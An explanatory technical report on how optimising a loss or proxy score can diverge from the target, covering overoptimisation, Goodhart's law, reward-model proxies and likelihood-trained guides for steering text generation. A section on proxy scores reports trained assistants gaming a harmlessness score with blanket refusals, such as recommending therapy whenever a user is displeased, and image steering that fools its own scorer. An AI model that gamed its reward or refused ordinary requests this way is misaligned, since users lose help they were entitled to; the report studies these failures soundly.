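# Does a lower training loss mean a better result on what one cares about?

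## What are a loss, a proxy and a target?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make a chosen quantity, called the training loss, small. The usual method is gradient descent, in which a program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The models that matter most here are language models, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as systems that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word. The largest have trillions of parameters.

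People train models to get correct translations, polite replies or good decisions, and hardly anyone wants a low loss for its own sake. The textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* calls machine learning indirect because practitioners care about some performance measure P, do not know how to influence it directly, and so reduce a cost J "in hope that it will improve P". How well founded that hope is depends on the cost, the measure and how far one reduces the cost.

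### Losses made from probabilities

Take five observations, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and a model that assigns a probability to each of the two values. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an observation x is minus the logarithm of the probability q(x) that the model gave it:

NLL(x) = −ln q(x)

The NLL of an observation is 0 if the model gave probability 1 to what actually happened, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and infinite if it gave 0. A model that gives each value a probability of 0.5 has an average NLL of 0.693 on the five observations. A model that gives 0.9 to the value 0 and 0.1 to the value 10 averages 0.545. The best possible model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, their actual frequencies, and averages 0.500.

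Now replace the five observations with a source p that produces 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, for as long as one likes. The expected NLL on data from that source is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

It is lowest when q equals p. Even then it is not zero, because the source is itself unpredictable; the remaining 0.500 is the entropy of the source, H(p). Whatever a model pays on top of that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

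KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

The KL divergence is 0.193 for the 0.5/0.5 model and 0.044 for the 0.9/0.1 model. H(p) doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. The 0.5/0.5 model has a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely outcomes, and the 0.9/0.1 model has a perplexity of 1.72. Perplexities on real text are larger. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, reports results for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested on 1.5 million other words from the same newspaper. The model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, the one that uses the previous word has 170, and the one that uses the previous two words has 109.

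Likelihood losses are popular for practical reasons. They are smooth, so a small change in a parameter produces a small, computable change in the loss, as gradient descent requires. An error rate doesn't work for gradient descent because it stays flat as the parameters move, then jumps when an answer flips. Likelihood losses also take little computation and need only the data. A document already contains the next word, for example, so no human has to judge the model's prediction.

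### What people want instead

The target is the quantity one cares about. A proxy is anything optimised in its place, and a training loss is one kind of proxy. A surrogate loss is a smooth loss that people train on because the target, such as the error rate, is hard to optimise directly. An attribute score measures how strongly an output shows a wanted property, such as politeness or freedom from toxicity, and usually comes from a second model trained to recognise that property. A politeness score can be the target in an experiment and still be only a proxy for what a human reader would call polite.

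*Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (Patel, 2023), a thesis on computer vision, collects cases where the training loss and the target differ. When the task is reading words in photographs, the target is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's reading into the right word. The common training loss is cross-entropy per character. A correct reading still incurs loss until the model assigns each character a probability close to 1, and two wrong readings with the same edit distance can have very different cross-entropies.

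The gap between a loss and a target can matter in practice. Patel took models already trained on the usual loss and trained them further, on the same data, with a learned smooth approximation to edit distance. Total edit distance improved by up to 39%, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. For locating text in a picture, where the same method approximated a different target, the improvement was only 4.25%.

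### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"A lower loss means a better result" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Of two models, the one with the lower loss is better on the target.
- (b) The loss and the target have the same best point.
- (c) Lowering the loss further never harms the target.

If (a) held for every pair of models, the other two claims would follow. The model with the lowest loss would beat every rival on the target, and each training step would produce a better model than the step before. Neither of these weaker claims implies (a), but people often establish one of them and then rely on (a).

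The five observations are enough to break all three. Suppose they are delays in minutes, and a one-parameter model must predict a single number x for every case. Training minimises the mean squared error. The user, however, loses in proportion to the size of the miss, so the target is a small mean absolute error. The arithmetic gives

mean squared error = (x − 2)² + 16

mean absolute error = 2 + 0.6x for x between 0 and 10, and 2 − x for x below 0

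The squared error is lowest at x = 2, where it equals 16, against 20 at x = 0. The absolute error is 3.2 at x = 2 and only 2 at x = 0. Moving the prediction from 0 to 2 therefore cuts the loss by a fifth but makes the result 60% worse. This refutes (a), because the model with the lower loss gives the worse result, and it refutes (b) in this case, because the two errors have different best points. The example is not unusual. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best prediction is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error, and these differ in lopsided data.

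For (c), we have to follow the prediction during training. Suppose we run gradient descent on the squared error twice, starting once from −6 and once from 10, and each step covers half the remaining distance to 2.

| Step | Squared error (both runs) | Prediction, run from −6 | Absolute error | Prediction, run from 10 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 32 | −2 | 4 | 6 | 5.6 |
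| 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16.25 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Limit | 16 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

The two runs have identical losses at every step, so nobody could tell them apart from their loss curves. They also start and finish with the same absolute error. In the run from 10, the result improves all the way, so (c) holds along that path. In the run from −6, the result is best after two steps, then gets worse while the loss keeps falling. This pattern is overshoot, which many papers call overoptimisation.

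Gneiting's simulation suggests that this is not limited to one-number models. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One, the "statistician", knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts its true mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician does worse on absolute error because he forecasts the mean. A forecaster with the same information who forecasts the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than either.

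Even when two losses have the same minimum, they can rank models differently. Suppose that, for the earlier source that produces 10 with probability 0.2, one model puts that probability at 0.02 and another at 0.45. Cross-entropy and squared error on the probability both have their minimum at the true value, 0.2. Yet squared error is lower for 0.02 (0.032 against 0.063), while cross-entropy is lower for 0.45 (0.638 against 0.799), because it heavily penalises near-certain predictions that turn out wrong. Here (b) is true and (a) is false. Forecasters have known this for some time. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) warns that the ranking of two forecasting methods may depend on which loss is used, even among the many losses with the same best forecast. Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, restates the point for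 forecasts of a mean.

(a) can still be a good bet in practice. For language models, *N-gram Language Models* is about right that better perplexity usually goes with better speech recognition or translation but does not guarantee it. Perplexity is therefore a convenient measure, but a test on the real task should confirm the result. In other fields, (a) is a worse bet. Patel reports that standard image similarity measures match people's judgments of which of two compressed images is closer to the original only slightly more often than chance. On one photograph, one of those measures ranked a compression method called BPG third of four, while five human evaluations ranked it first.

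### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is a more familiar way for a falling loss to mislead. A model that is flexible enough can memorise its training sample, quirks included, so that its loss on the sample falls while its loss on new data rises. Practitioners catch this by keeping some data out of training and stopping when the loss on that data starts to rise. Collecting more data generally reduces overfitting.

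Neither remedy fixes the problem with the five observations. If we drew a million numbers from the same source instead of five, the mean would still be about 2 and the median still 0. Squared error on fresh data is also lowest near 2, so a check on held-out loss would let the run that starts at −6 continue past 0, where absolute error is lowest. Only measuring the absolute error itself would show that it starts to rise there. Gneiting's statistician is an even clearer example, because a forecaster who already knows the process has no sample to overfit.

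The two problems have a similar structure, usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means the thing being optimised, which is the proxy in this report's terms. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) proposes a stronger version, in which optimising the measure effectively makes the thing it stands for get worse, rather than just stop improving.

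Sohl-Dickstein's essay distinguishes two substitutions but calls the problems that result from either one "overfitting", which blurs the distinction. Someone who wants accurate labels on new images substitutes a training set for the new images and a smooth loss for accuracy. More data fixes only the problems caused by the first substitution. The essay's demonstration, in which a ten-parameter curve passes exactly through ten points and swings wildly between them, is also an example of the first.

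In the strong version, the goal can also end up much worse than if nobody had optimised at all, which requires more than the proxy and the goal having different best points. In the five-number example, training leaves the user worse off only if the starting prediction lies between −1.2 and 2, already close to the median. From any other starting point, training helps on balance, even when it overshoots. The LessWrong post *Constructing Goodhart* similarly calls it "surprisingly non-trivial", given how common the problem seems to be in the world, to build a model in which optimising something almost right does worse than not optimising.

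## Is the point of lowest loss also the best point for a differentiable score?

With the five delays, squared error and absolute error had different best points. The conjecture is that this happens beyond that lopsided example, and that apart from some special cases, the minimiser of a loss such as NLL (the parameter setting or distribution where the loss is lowest) is not the best point for a differentiable attribute score. A score is differentiable if it changes smoothly as the model does, as the average politeness of a model's replies would. If the conjecture is right, the language model that best predicts its data nearly always has close neighbours that predict the data slightly worse and are politer.

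The idea has no clear originator. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, came close to it while studying how errors in assumed probabilities affect results such as a customer's waiting time in a queue. He remarks that unless the score is constant, the starting distribution is not "locally optimal", because some shift in probability always improves the score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) argues that nobody had optimised the initial language model for the score, "so there is no reason why it would sit at an extremum". Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, test by experiment whether better likelihood must mean better generated text.

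This is consistent with the usual case for likelihood. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call NLL "classically optimal when training from scratch", though they doubt that its assumptions hold in later training, where the model already knows a lot and the example answers can be long and noisy. But that classical optimality is about recovering the distribution that produced the data. If the data are only moderately polite, a model that matches their distribution perfectly will produce text that is only moderately polite.

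### A small step away from the minimum

Write L(θ) for the loss at parameters θ, A(θ) for the model's mean attribute score, and θ* for the minimiser. Suppose that θ* is an interior point, so the parameters can move a little in every direction. The slope of the loss at θ* must then be zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. The score has no such reason to be flat there. Let g be its gradient at θ*, the list of its slopes with one entry per parameter, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. For a small step δ,

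A(θ* + δ) ≈ A(θ*) + gᵀδ

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

A step of t·g from θ* raises the score by t·gᵀg and the loss by ½t²·gᵀHg. Halving t halves the rise in score but quarters the rise in loss. So if g is not zero, a small enough step raises the score, and θ* is not the best point for it. This argument works for any smooth loss.

For the delays, moving the prediction from 2 to 1.6 raises the squared error from 16 to 16.16, or 1%, and cuts the absolute error from 3.2 to 2.96, or 7.5%. Moving it only to 1.96 raises the squared error by 0.01%, a hundredth as much, and cuts the absolute error by 0.75%, a tenth as much.

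Real training usually stops before reaching the exact minimum, so the loss still has some slope. This hardly matters, because a small step at right angles to that slope can raise the score at first order while changing the loss only at second order. Such a step fails to do this only if the gradients of the loss and the score lie along the same line.

With more than one parameter, some steps are better value than others. Suppose that we accept a loss increase of ε and want the largest gain in the score. We maximise gᵀδ subject to ½δᵀHδ = ε. At the best step the gradients of these two quantities are parallel, so g = μHδ for some number μ. If H is invertible, the best direction is H⁻¹g. Putting this back into the constraint gives 1/μ = √(2ε / gᵀH⁻¹g), and therefore

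gain ≈ √(2ε gᵀH⁻¹g)

For the delays, the slope of the absolute error has size 0.6 and H is 2. An allowance of 0.16 therefore gives a gain of √(2 × 0.16 × 0.18) = 0.24, as above.

To see what H⁻¹ does, suppose the loss is ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²) and the score is θ₁ + θ₂. Both parameters raise the score equally, but moving θ₂ away from the minimum raises the loss a hundred times as much as moving θ₁ the same distance. If the loss may rise by ε = 0.005, a step straight along g raises the score by 0.020, while a step along H⁻¹g, which is almost entirely in θ₁, raises it by 0.100.

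If the model matches the data source exactly at its NLL minimum, the extra loss after a step δ is the KL divergence between the old model and the new one. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives that this divergence is ½δᵀFδ plus third-order terms, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the model's probabilities shift as its parameters move. H therefore equals F in this case. Large networks have many redundant parameters, so F is often not invertible. But a step that leaves all the probabilities unchanged also leaves the mean score unchanged, so one can drop such directions before applying the formula.

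### Reweighting a whole distribution

Parameters are only one way to describe a distribution over texts, and the result is cleaner without them. Let p be the data source, which is where NLL is lowest, and let a(x) be the score of text x. For a reweighting strength λ, define

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λa(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) exp(λa(x))

Each text's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) shows by differentiation that the mean score rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the score. For small λ the gain is therefore about λVar(a), with the variance taken under p.

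The cost takes one more line. Reweighting changes the NLL of a text x by ln Z − λa(x), which averages ln Z − λE[a] on the data. Since ln Z = λE[a] + ½λ²Var(a) + smaller terms, the parts proportional to λ cancel, and

extra NLL ≈ ½λ²Var(a)

Again, the gain is proportional to the size of the change, and the increase in NLL is proportional to its square. Eliminating λ gives a gain of about √(2εVar(a)) for an allowed NLL increase of ε.

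Suppose 10% of texts have some attribute, so a(x) is 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest, and Var(a) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The table compares the exact results with the small-step estimates. Increases in NLL are for a whole text and are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| λ | Share with the attribute | Estimated share | Extra NLL | Estimated extra NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.94% | 10.90% | 0.00046 | 0.00045 |
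| 0.5 | 15.5% | 14.5% | 0.0129 | 0.0113 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 19.0% | 0.0586 | 0.0450 |
| 3 | 69.1% | 37.0% | 0.768 | 0.405 |

At λ = 0.1, the share rises by almost a percentage point and the NLL rises by about 0.0005 nats. Detecting this difference in NLL at two standard errors would take about 17,000 fresh texts. At λ = 3, the estimates are very inaccurate. As λ grows without limit, the share approaches 100% and the NLL goes to infinity, because the model's probability for the nine in ten texts that lack the attribute approaches zero.

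*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, uses a theorem from information geometry to show that, among all distributions with a given mean score, the unique one with the smallest KL divergence from the original has exponential form, so no other reweighting does better by that measure. However, their divergence is KL(p_λ‖p), which treats the new distribution as the true one, whereas the extra NLL on the data is KL(p‖p_λ). Minimising the extra NLL exactly requires weights proportional to 1/(c − a(x)), with c a constant, instead of exponential ones. The two weightings agree to leading order for small steps and are the same for a yes-or-no attribute.

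Lam's theorem covers the small-step case. The best mean score within a divergence η of the starting distribution is

E[a] + √(2Var(a)η) + κ₃η / (3Var(a)) + smaller terms

where κ₃, the third cumulant, measures how lopsided the scores are. The theorem requires a score that isn't constant and whose extreme values are rare enough for the exponential weights to have a finite average. Any bounded score, such as a classifier's probability, passes that second requirement. In the table's example κ₃ is positive because the attribute is rare, which is why the actual shares run ahead of the estimates.

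Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, remove the approximation altogether. In the notation used here, the exact gain at any strength is

[KL(p‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖p)] / λ

For λ = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.00046 and 0.00047, and their sum divided by 0.1 is 0.0094, which is the rise in the share. The gain also equals a covariance under the original model, so one can use that model's outputs and their scores to estimate, before any further training, how much the score can rise.

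A real model can't reweight texts one by one, since changing a parameter changes the probabilities of many texts at once. Lam shows that, to first order, free reweighting gains at least as much as any change of parameters for the same KL divergence. In the earlier formula, gᵀH⁻¹g is at most Var(a) when the model matches its data, so the distribution result is an upper bound on the parameter result.

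### Where the argument breaks down

If every text the model can produce has the same score, the variance is zero and the score cannot be improved. Lam excludes this case by assumption. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026), which uses his expansion to find worst cases instead of best ones, adds that the formula still holds trivially in this case.

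A score can also be the loss on a different scale. Perplexity on the training distribution rises and falls with the cross-entropy, so the two have the same best point. Researchers often measure fluency with a different perplexity, the one that a separate language model assigns to generated text, which is not a function of the training loss.

Sometimes people want the same rate as in the data. Someone simulating customer emails may want 10% of them to be polite if 10% of real ones are. A model that matches the data is then already at the best point, and raising the share would be a mistake. Khalifa and colleagues build their method around target rates like this, and give the example of a model that writes only about sports and mentions female characters in half its texts. The lowest-loss model would already meet the second target if half the original texts mentioned female characters, but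 not if only a fifth did.

The proof also assumed that the parameters can move in every direction. Suppose that the attribute never occurs in the data. The lowest-loss model then gives it a share of zero, and since no share can be negative, the minimum lies on a boundary, where the loss need not be flat. Raising the share from 0 to 1% adds 0.01 nats of loss, compared with about 0.0005 for going from 10% to 11% when 10% of the texts have the attribute. A better-scoring model still exists, but the loss now rises in proportion to the gain in score. If instead every text has the attribute, the minimum lies on the opposite boundary, and the lowest-loss model also has the best score.

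Accuracy on a fixed test set moves in jumps, so a tiny step away from the minimum changes no answers. The local argument therefore doesn't apply, and the minimiser may not be best for accuracy. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the minimiser can be badly wrong in such a case. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. Each outcome also includes three irrelevant yes-or-no details, which come out "yes" 25% of the time for the good option and 75% for the bad one. The agent's model has one adjustable rate per option and must use it for both success and the details. Maximum likelihood sets each rate to the average over all four items, which is 37.5% for the good option and 62.5% for the bad one, so the agent picks the bad one. A slight change to these rates would not change the choice, but fitting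 the same model to success alone moves them to 75% and 25%, and the agent then picks the good option.

The exception for people who want the data's own rate holds only when the model is flexible enough to match the data. At its lowest possible loss, the restricted model in this example gives a success rate of 37.5% for an option that succeeds 75% of the time.

### How much is the nearby point worth?

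The result establishes only that a better point exists nearby. Raising the loss by ε nats improves the score by about √(2ε) standard deviations, so 0.02 nats gives a fifth of a standard deviation and half a nat gives roughly one. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this is exact when the scores follow a bell curve and ε is measured by KL(p_λ‖p).) If texts barely differ in politeness, even a whole standard deviation may be imperceptible.

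The square-root law has been observed in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports on language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained to score highly under a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a reply. The score was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The researchers took this as a sign that most of the training stays within the small-step region.

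The score doesn't keep rising indefinitely as the model moves further from its starting point. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) confirms this for a form of the same training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The experimenters rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point, and once the square root of the KL divergence passed about 0.4, the score levelled off or fell. Because they rewarded distance itself, the run doesn't show what the best reweighting could achieve at the same distance, but it does show that moving further doesn't guarantee a higher score.

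The result also doesn't imply that training passes through the better point on its way to the minimum. In the earlier run, the prediction fell from 10 to the minimum at 2 and never reached 1.6, a better prediction just beyond it. A later section covers when training does pass a peak in the score.

Methods that aim for the better points often fall short of them too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the theoretical limit on two tasks, safety and summarisation. Best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one that scores highest, came close to the limit. Three widely used training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, scored substantially lower at the same divergence.

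### When the score is itself a proxy

So far, a(x) has been the quality people want, such as politeness. If a(x) is instead a classifier's politeness score, the proof applies to that score and not to politeness itself.

For a small step λ, reweighting by a classifier score a changes the mean of the true attribute t by about λCov(t, a), which is the small-λ version of the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the gain at a fixed KL budget, which equals the gain from reweighting by t itself multiplied by the correlation between t and a. If the correlation is zero, there is no first-order gain, and if it is negative, the true attribute gets worse from the first step.

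Suppose that 10% of texts are polite, and that a classifier flags 80% of the polite ones and 5% of the others as polite. Its correlation with real politeness is 0.68. Reweighting the texts by its verdicts with λ = 0.1 raises the flagged share from 12.5% to 13.6%, but the polite share only from 10% to 10.7%. As λ increases without limit, the flagged share approaches 100%, but the polite share approaches only 64%.

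Combining several imperfect scores can help, within limits. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves a guarantee for a small reweighting of strength β by such a mixture. Leaving out terms in β², the gain on the true score is at least

β[V − √(V × E)]

Here V is the variance of the best possible prediction of the true score from the imperfect ones, and E is the part of the mixture's squared error that a better mixture would remove. A perfect mixture has E = 0 and gains βV. If the imperfect scores don't fully determine the true score, this is still less than the true score itself would give. Once E reaches V, a gain is no longer guaranteed, although the actual gain may still be positive.

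An output's score can differ from what a separate measurement shows. *ScoreDial* (2026) describes a system that sets visual attributes of generated images to requested values, using a scoring model trained on a limited number of human ratings. In one test, the researchers stopped giving the image generator the requested value directly and steered it only through the scoring model. The images' scores still matched the requested values almost exactly, with average errors of 0.008 to 0.015. But when measured with a separate model that wasn't used for steering, the attributes had moved less than half as far as under the full system. The paper concludes that "low error under R is not sufficient evidence of attribute movement", where R is the scoring model.

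A similar problem occurs with text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, at an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The paper's explanation is that a simple refusal is probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and is easier to learn than being helpful.

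## What happens when text is steered by a model trained for likelihood?

A language model writes one word at a time, so it can't reweight finished texts by their scores the way we did in theory in the last section. In controllable generation, the language model gives probabilities for the next word, and a second model, the guide, adjusts them according to the chance that the finished text will have the desired attribute. Developers often train the guide for likelihood too, but it is used to correct another model's choices, so a guide that predicts text better may steer it worse.

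### From the next word to the finished text

Let p(x) be the language model's probability that the next word is x, and let c(x) be the chance that the finished text has the attribute if x comes next. By Bayes' rule, the right probability for x is then proportional to

p(x) · c(x)

Calculating c(x) exactly is hard because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 words. Some systems train a neural network to estimate c(x) from the words so far, and others estimate it by sampling a few continuations. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, instead compute the sum exactly, but for a much simpler model that imitates the language model.

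That simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the state alone determines the probabilities of the current word and of the next state. The attribute classifier gives every word a weight between 0 and 1. For example, a text's nontoxicity is the product of its words' weights.

Suppose there are only two states. Words in the "calm" state have a weight of 1, and words in the "angry" state have an average weight of 0.6. Calm follows calm 90% of the time, and angry follows angry 80% of the time. The expected weight of the next word is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 from the calm state and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 from the angry state. The program reuses these results to calculate the expected product of the next two words' weights: 0.9 × 1 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.905 from calm, and 0.518 from angry. Each further word takes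 one more round of the same arithmetic, even though it multiplies the number of possible continuations by 50,000.

TRACE trains an HMM with 4,096 states on 10 million texts generated by the language model GPT-2 Large. Sampling those texts and training the HMM took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. After that, fitting the word weights for a new attribute takes ten seconds or less, and steering adds about 10% to generation time.

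The word weights are crude because they ignore context. Their cross-entropy on toxicity labels is 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. But in Weng and colleagues' comparison, TRACE, which uses these weights, produced text that was much less toxic than that of GeDi and FUDGE, two systems with neural guides. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts, was 0.187 for TRACE, 0.302 for FUDGE, 0.363 for GeDi and 0.385 for unsteered GPT-2 Large.

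The guidance strength α fixes how far the guide can move the language model. TRACE replaces c(x) with

c′(x) = σ(α ln [c(x) / (1 − c(x))]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

which raises the odds of getting the attribute to the power α. At α = 1 nothing changes. When c is small, c′ is close to c to the power α, so this is roughly the exponential reweighting of the last section, applied word by word.

For example, suppose the language model gives "arena" a probability of 60% and a comma 10%, and the guide's estimated chance of a nontoxic text is 0.05 after "arena" and 0.20 after the comma. At α = 1, "arena" is 1.5 times as likely as the comma. At α = 3, the comma is about 11 times as likely as "arena". If the guide's value for the comma had been 0.06, "arena" would still be more than three times as likely at α = 3. A high guidance strength magnifies every difference between the guide's values, including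 differences that come from the guide's errors.

### Training the guide on a different loss

Weng and colleagues trained their HMM by maximum likelihood. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether training with other losses would produce a better guide for TRACE. Two of their guides were still trained for likelihood. EM-MLE is the published TRACE model, fitted by an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the probabilities. SGD-MLE lowers the same loss by gradient descent.

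The other guides are "model-aligned", meaning that their losses use the probabilities that the language model gives to texts. Write q for the HMM's distribution over whole texts and p for the language model's. SGD-RKL starts from the finished EM-MLE model and then maximises

−KL(q‖p) + βH(q)

on texts drawn from the HMM. The entropy term, with β = 0.3, rewards variety. SGD-MSE minimises the average of (ln q(x) − ln p(x))² on texts drawn from the language model.

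The likelihood-trained guides also learn from the language model, because GPT-2 Large generated their training texts. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) points out, for an earlier system of this kind, that maximum likelihood on such samples minimises KL(p‖q). If an HMM could match GPT-2 exactly, maximum likelihood, the squared error and the reverse KL divergence without its entropy term would all have the same optimum, q = p. An HMM can't, so each loss leads to a different compromise.

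Suppose the language model's distribution p gives texts A and B probability 0.495 each and a garbled text C probability 0.01. The HMM's distribution q must be either broad, with probability one third for each text, or narrow, with 0.98 for A and 0.01 each for B and C. Maximum likelihood selects the broad model, because KL(p‖q) is 0.36 for it and 1.59 for the narrow one, but a third of the broad model's output is garbled. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is 0.91 for the broad model and 0.63 for the narrow one, so minimizing it selects the narrow model, which almost never writes C or B.

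To compare the losses at equal size, Liu and colleagues trained guides with 512 hidden states on each one, including RKL+H, a second reverse-KL variant with higher entropy. A higher log-likelihood means better prediction. The last column gives the perplexity of the steered text as a proxy for fluency, where lower means more fluent.

| Guide | Validation log-likelihood | KL(q‖p) | Squared error | Toxicity | Perplexity of steered text |
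|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-MLE | −6.09 | 1.60 | 3.40 | 0.149 | 7,355 |
| SGD-MLE | −6.11 | 1.65 | 3.40 | 0.147 | 55.7 |
| SGD-RKL | −6.76 | 1.40 | 2.09 | 0.158 | 29.4 |
| RKL+H | −6.85 | 1.72 | 3.08 | 0.151 | 26.8 |
| SGD-MSE | −6.12 | 1.56 | 2.60 | 0.153 | 27.3 |

The guide with the best log-likelihood led to text with by far the worst perplexity. SGD-MSE is only 0.03 worse on log-likelihood, but the perplexity of its text is about 270 times lower. If the target is fluent text, this result strongly contradicts claim (a) from the first section, that the model with the lower loss is better on the target.

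No other column reliably predicts the perplexity either. RKL+H has the worst KL(q‖p) of the five guides but the best perplexity. The squared error separates the likelihood-trained guides from the other three, but among those three, the guide with the lowest error has the highest perplexity. Liu and colleagues conclude that the result is determined by the training objective, "not by any single intrinsic metric".

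Their main experiment uses larger guides and varies the guidance strength α. Between α = 1 and α = 5, the perplexity of the steered text rose from 36.7 to 206.6 with EM-MLE as the guide, and from 38.0 to 656.7 with SGD-MLE. At α = 3, perplexity was 27.5 with SGD-RKL and 26.5 with SGD-MSE. Weng and colleagues report 25.6 for GPT-2 Large without steering, so the model-aligned guides appear to reduce fluency very little even at α = 3.

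The guides in the main experiment differ in size, which could confound the comparison, but each likelihood-trained guide can be compared with a model-aligned guide of the same size. SGD-MLE and SGD-MSE both have 2,048 states, while EM-MLE and SGD-RKL both have 4,096, because SGD-RKL starts from EM-MLE. The evidence is weaker for a claim in the paper's appendix that a 256-state model-aligned guide beats the 4,096-state EM-MLE guide on both perplexity (26.5 against 36.7) and toxicity (0.150 against 0.187). The EM-MLE perplexity is the one measured at α = 1, whereas the appendix tests its guides at α = 3, so some of the difference in toxicity probably comes from stronger guidance.

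### Why early stopping scores so well

Liu and colleagues trace the failures to extreme hidden states. For each state, they calculated the expected nontoxicity of the next 32 words. In EM-MLE the average is 0.069 and the highest value is 0.999, compared with highest values of 0.347 in SGD-RKL and 0.167 in SGD-MSE. In one of their examples, the language model strongly favours the word "arena", but the likelihood-trained guide overestimates the chance that "of bloodshed" will follow, so the system writes a comma instead.

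Some of the extreme states are also "traps", which tend to follow themselves. One state in EM-MLE produces capital initials, as in acronyms. It follows itself with probability 0.965, so the model stays in it for about 29 words on average, and its expected nontoxicity is 0.406, six times the average. The strongest trap produces the end-of-text marker, follows itself with probability 1 and has a nontoxicity of almost exactly 1.

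The formula for c′ shows how strongly such a state attracts the text. If we ignore the words already written, then at α = 1 the guide multiplies the probability of a word that leads to the end-of-text state by a factor 14 times as large as the one for a word that leads to an average state. This ratio is about 2,500 at α = 3 and about 450,000 at α = 5. The language model gives a very low probability to ending a text in mid-sentence, but that can't offset such a large ratio for long.

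The outputs fit this account. With EM-MLE, 6.45% of texts were three words long or shorter, compared with 0.34% for SGD-RKL and 0.47% for SGD-MSE. Texts with a perplexity below 2, which contain only the end-of-text marker, made up 1.33% of EM-MLE's output and about a third of one per cent for the model-aligned guides. Texts with a perplexity above 200, which Liu and colleagues attribute to end-of-text markers in nonsensical places, made up 0.86% for EM-MLE and just over 0.2% for the model-aligned guides.

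Likelihood-trained guides have been described as overconfident, but their prediction for the end-of-text state is correct, because a finished text stays finished and can't turn toxic later. Zhang and colleagues build this rule into their HMM by allowing only another end-of-text marker to follow the first. No word's weight exceeds 1, so each further word lowers the product of the weights or leaves it unchanged, and stopping at once is always the least toxic option. With an average weight of 0.92 per word, for example, the product falls to 0.07 after 32 words.

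This suggests another explanation of the result, that SGD-RKL and SGD-MSE may steer better partly because they describe finished texts less accurately. Neither has a state with a nontoxicity near 1, and neither has an end-of-text state among its ten strongest traps. Liu and colleagues don't test this possibility. A simple test would be to forbid the end-of-text marker in mid-sentence and measure how much of the gap between the guides remains.

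Traps alone don't explain the failures. SGD-MSE has a state that follows itself with probability 0.961, but the state's nontoxicity is close to the guide's average, so the guidance doesn't push text towards it. SGD-RKL has a trap that produces fragments of blog names. That trap's nontoxicity is 0.291, against an average of 0.055, but the text SGD-RKL guides stays fluent.

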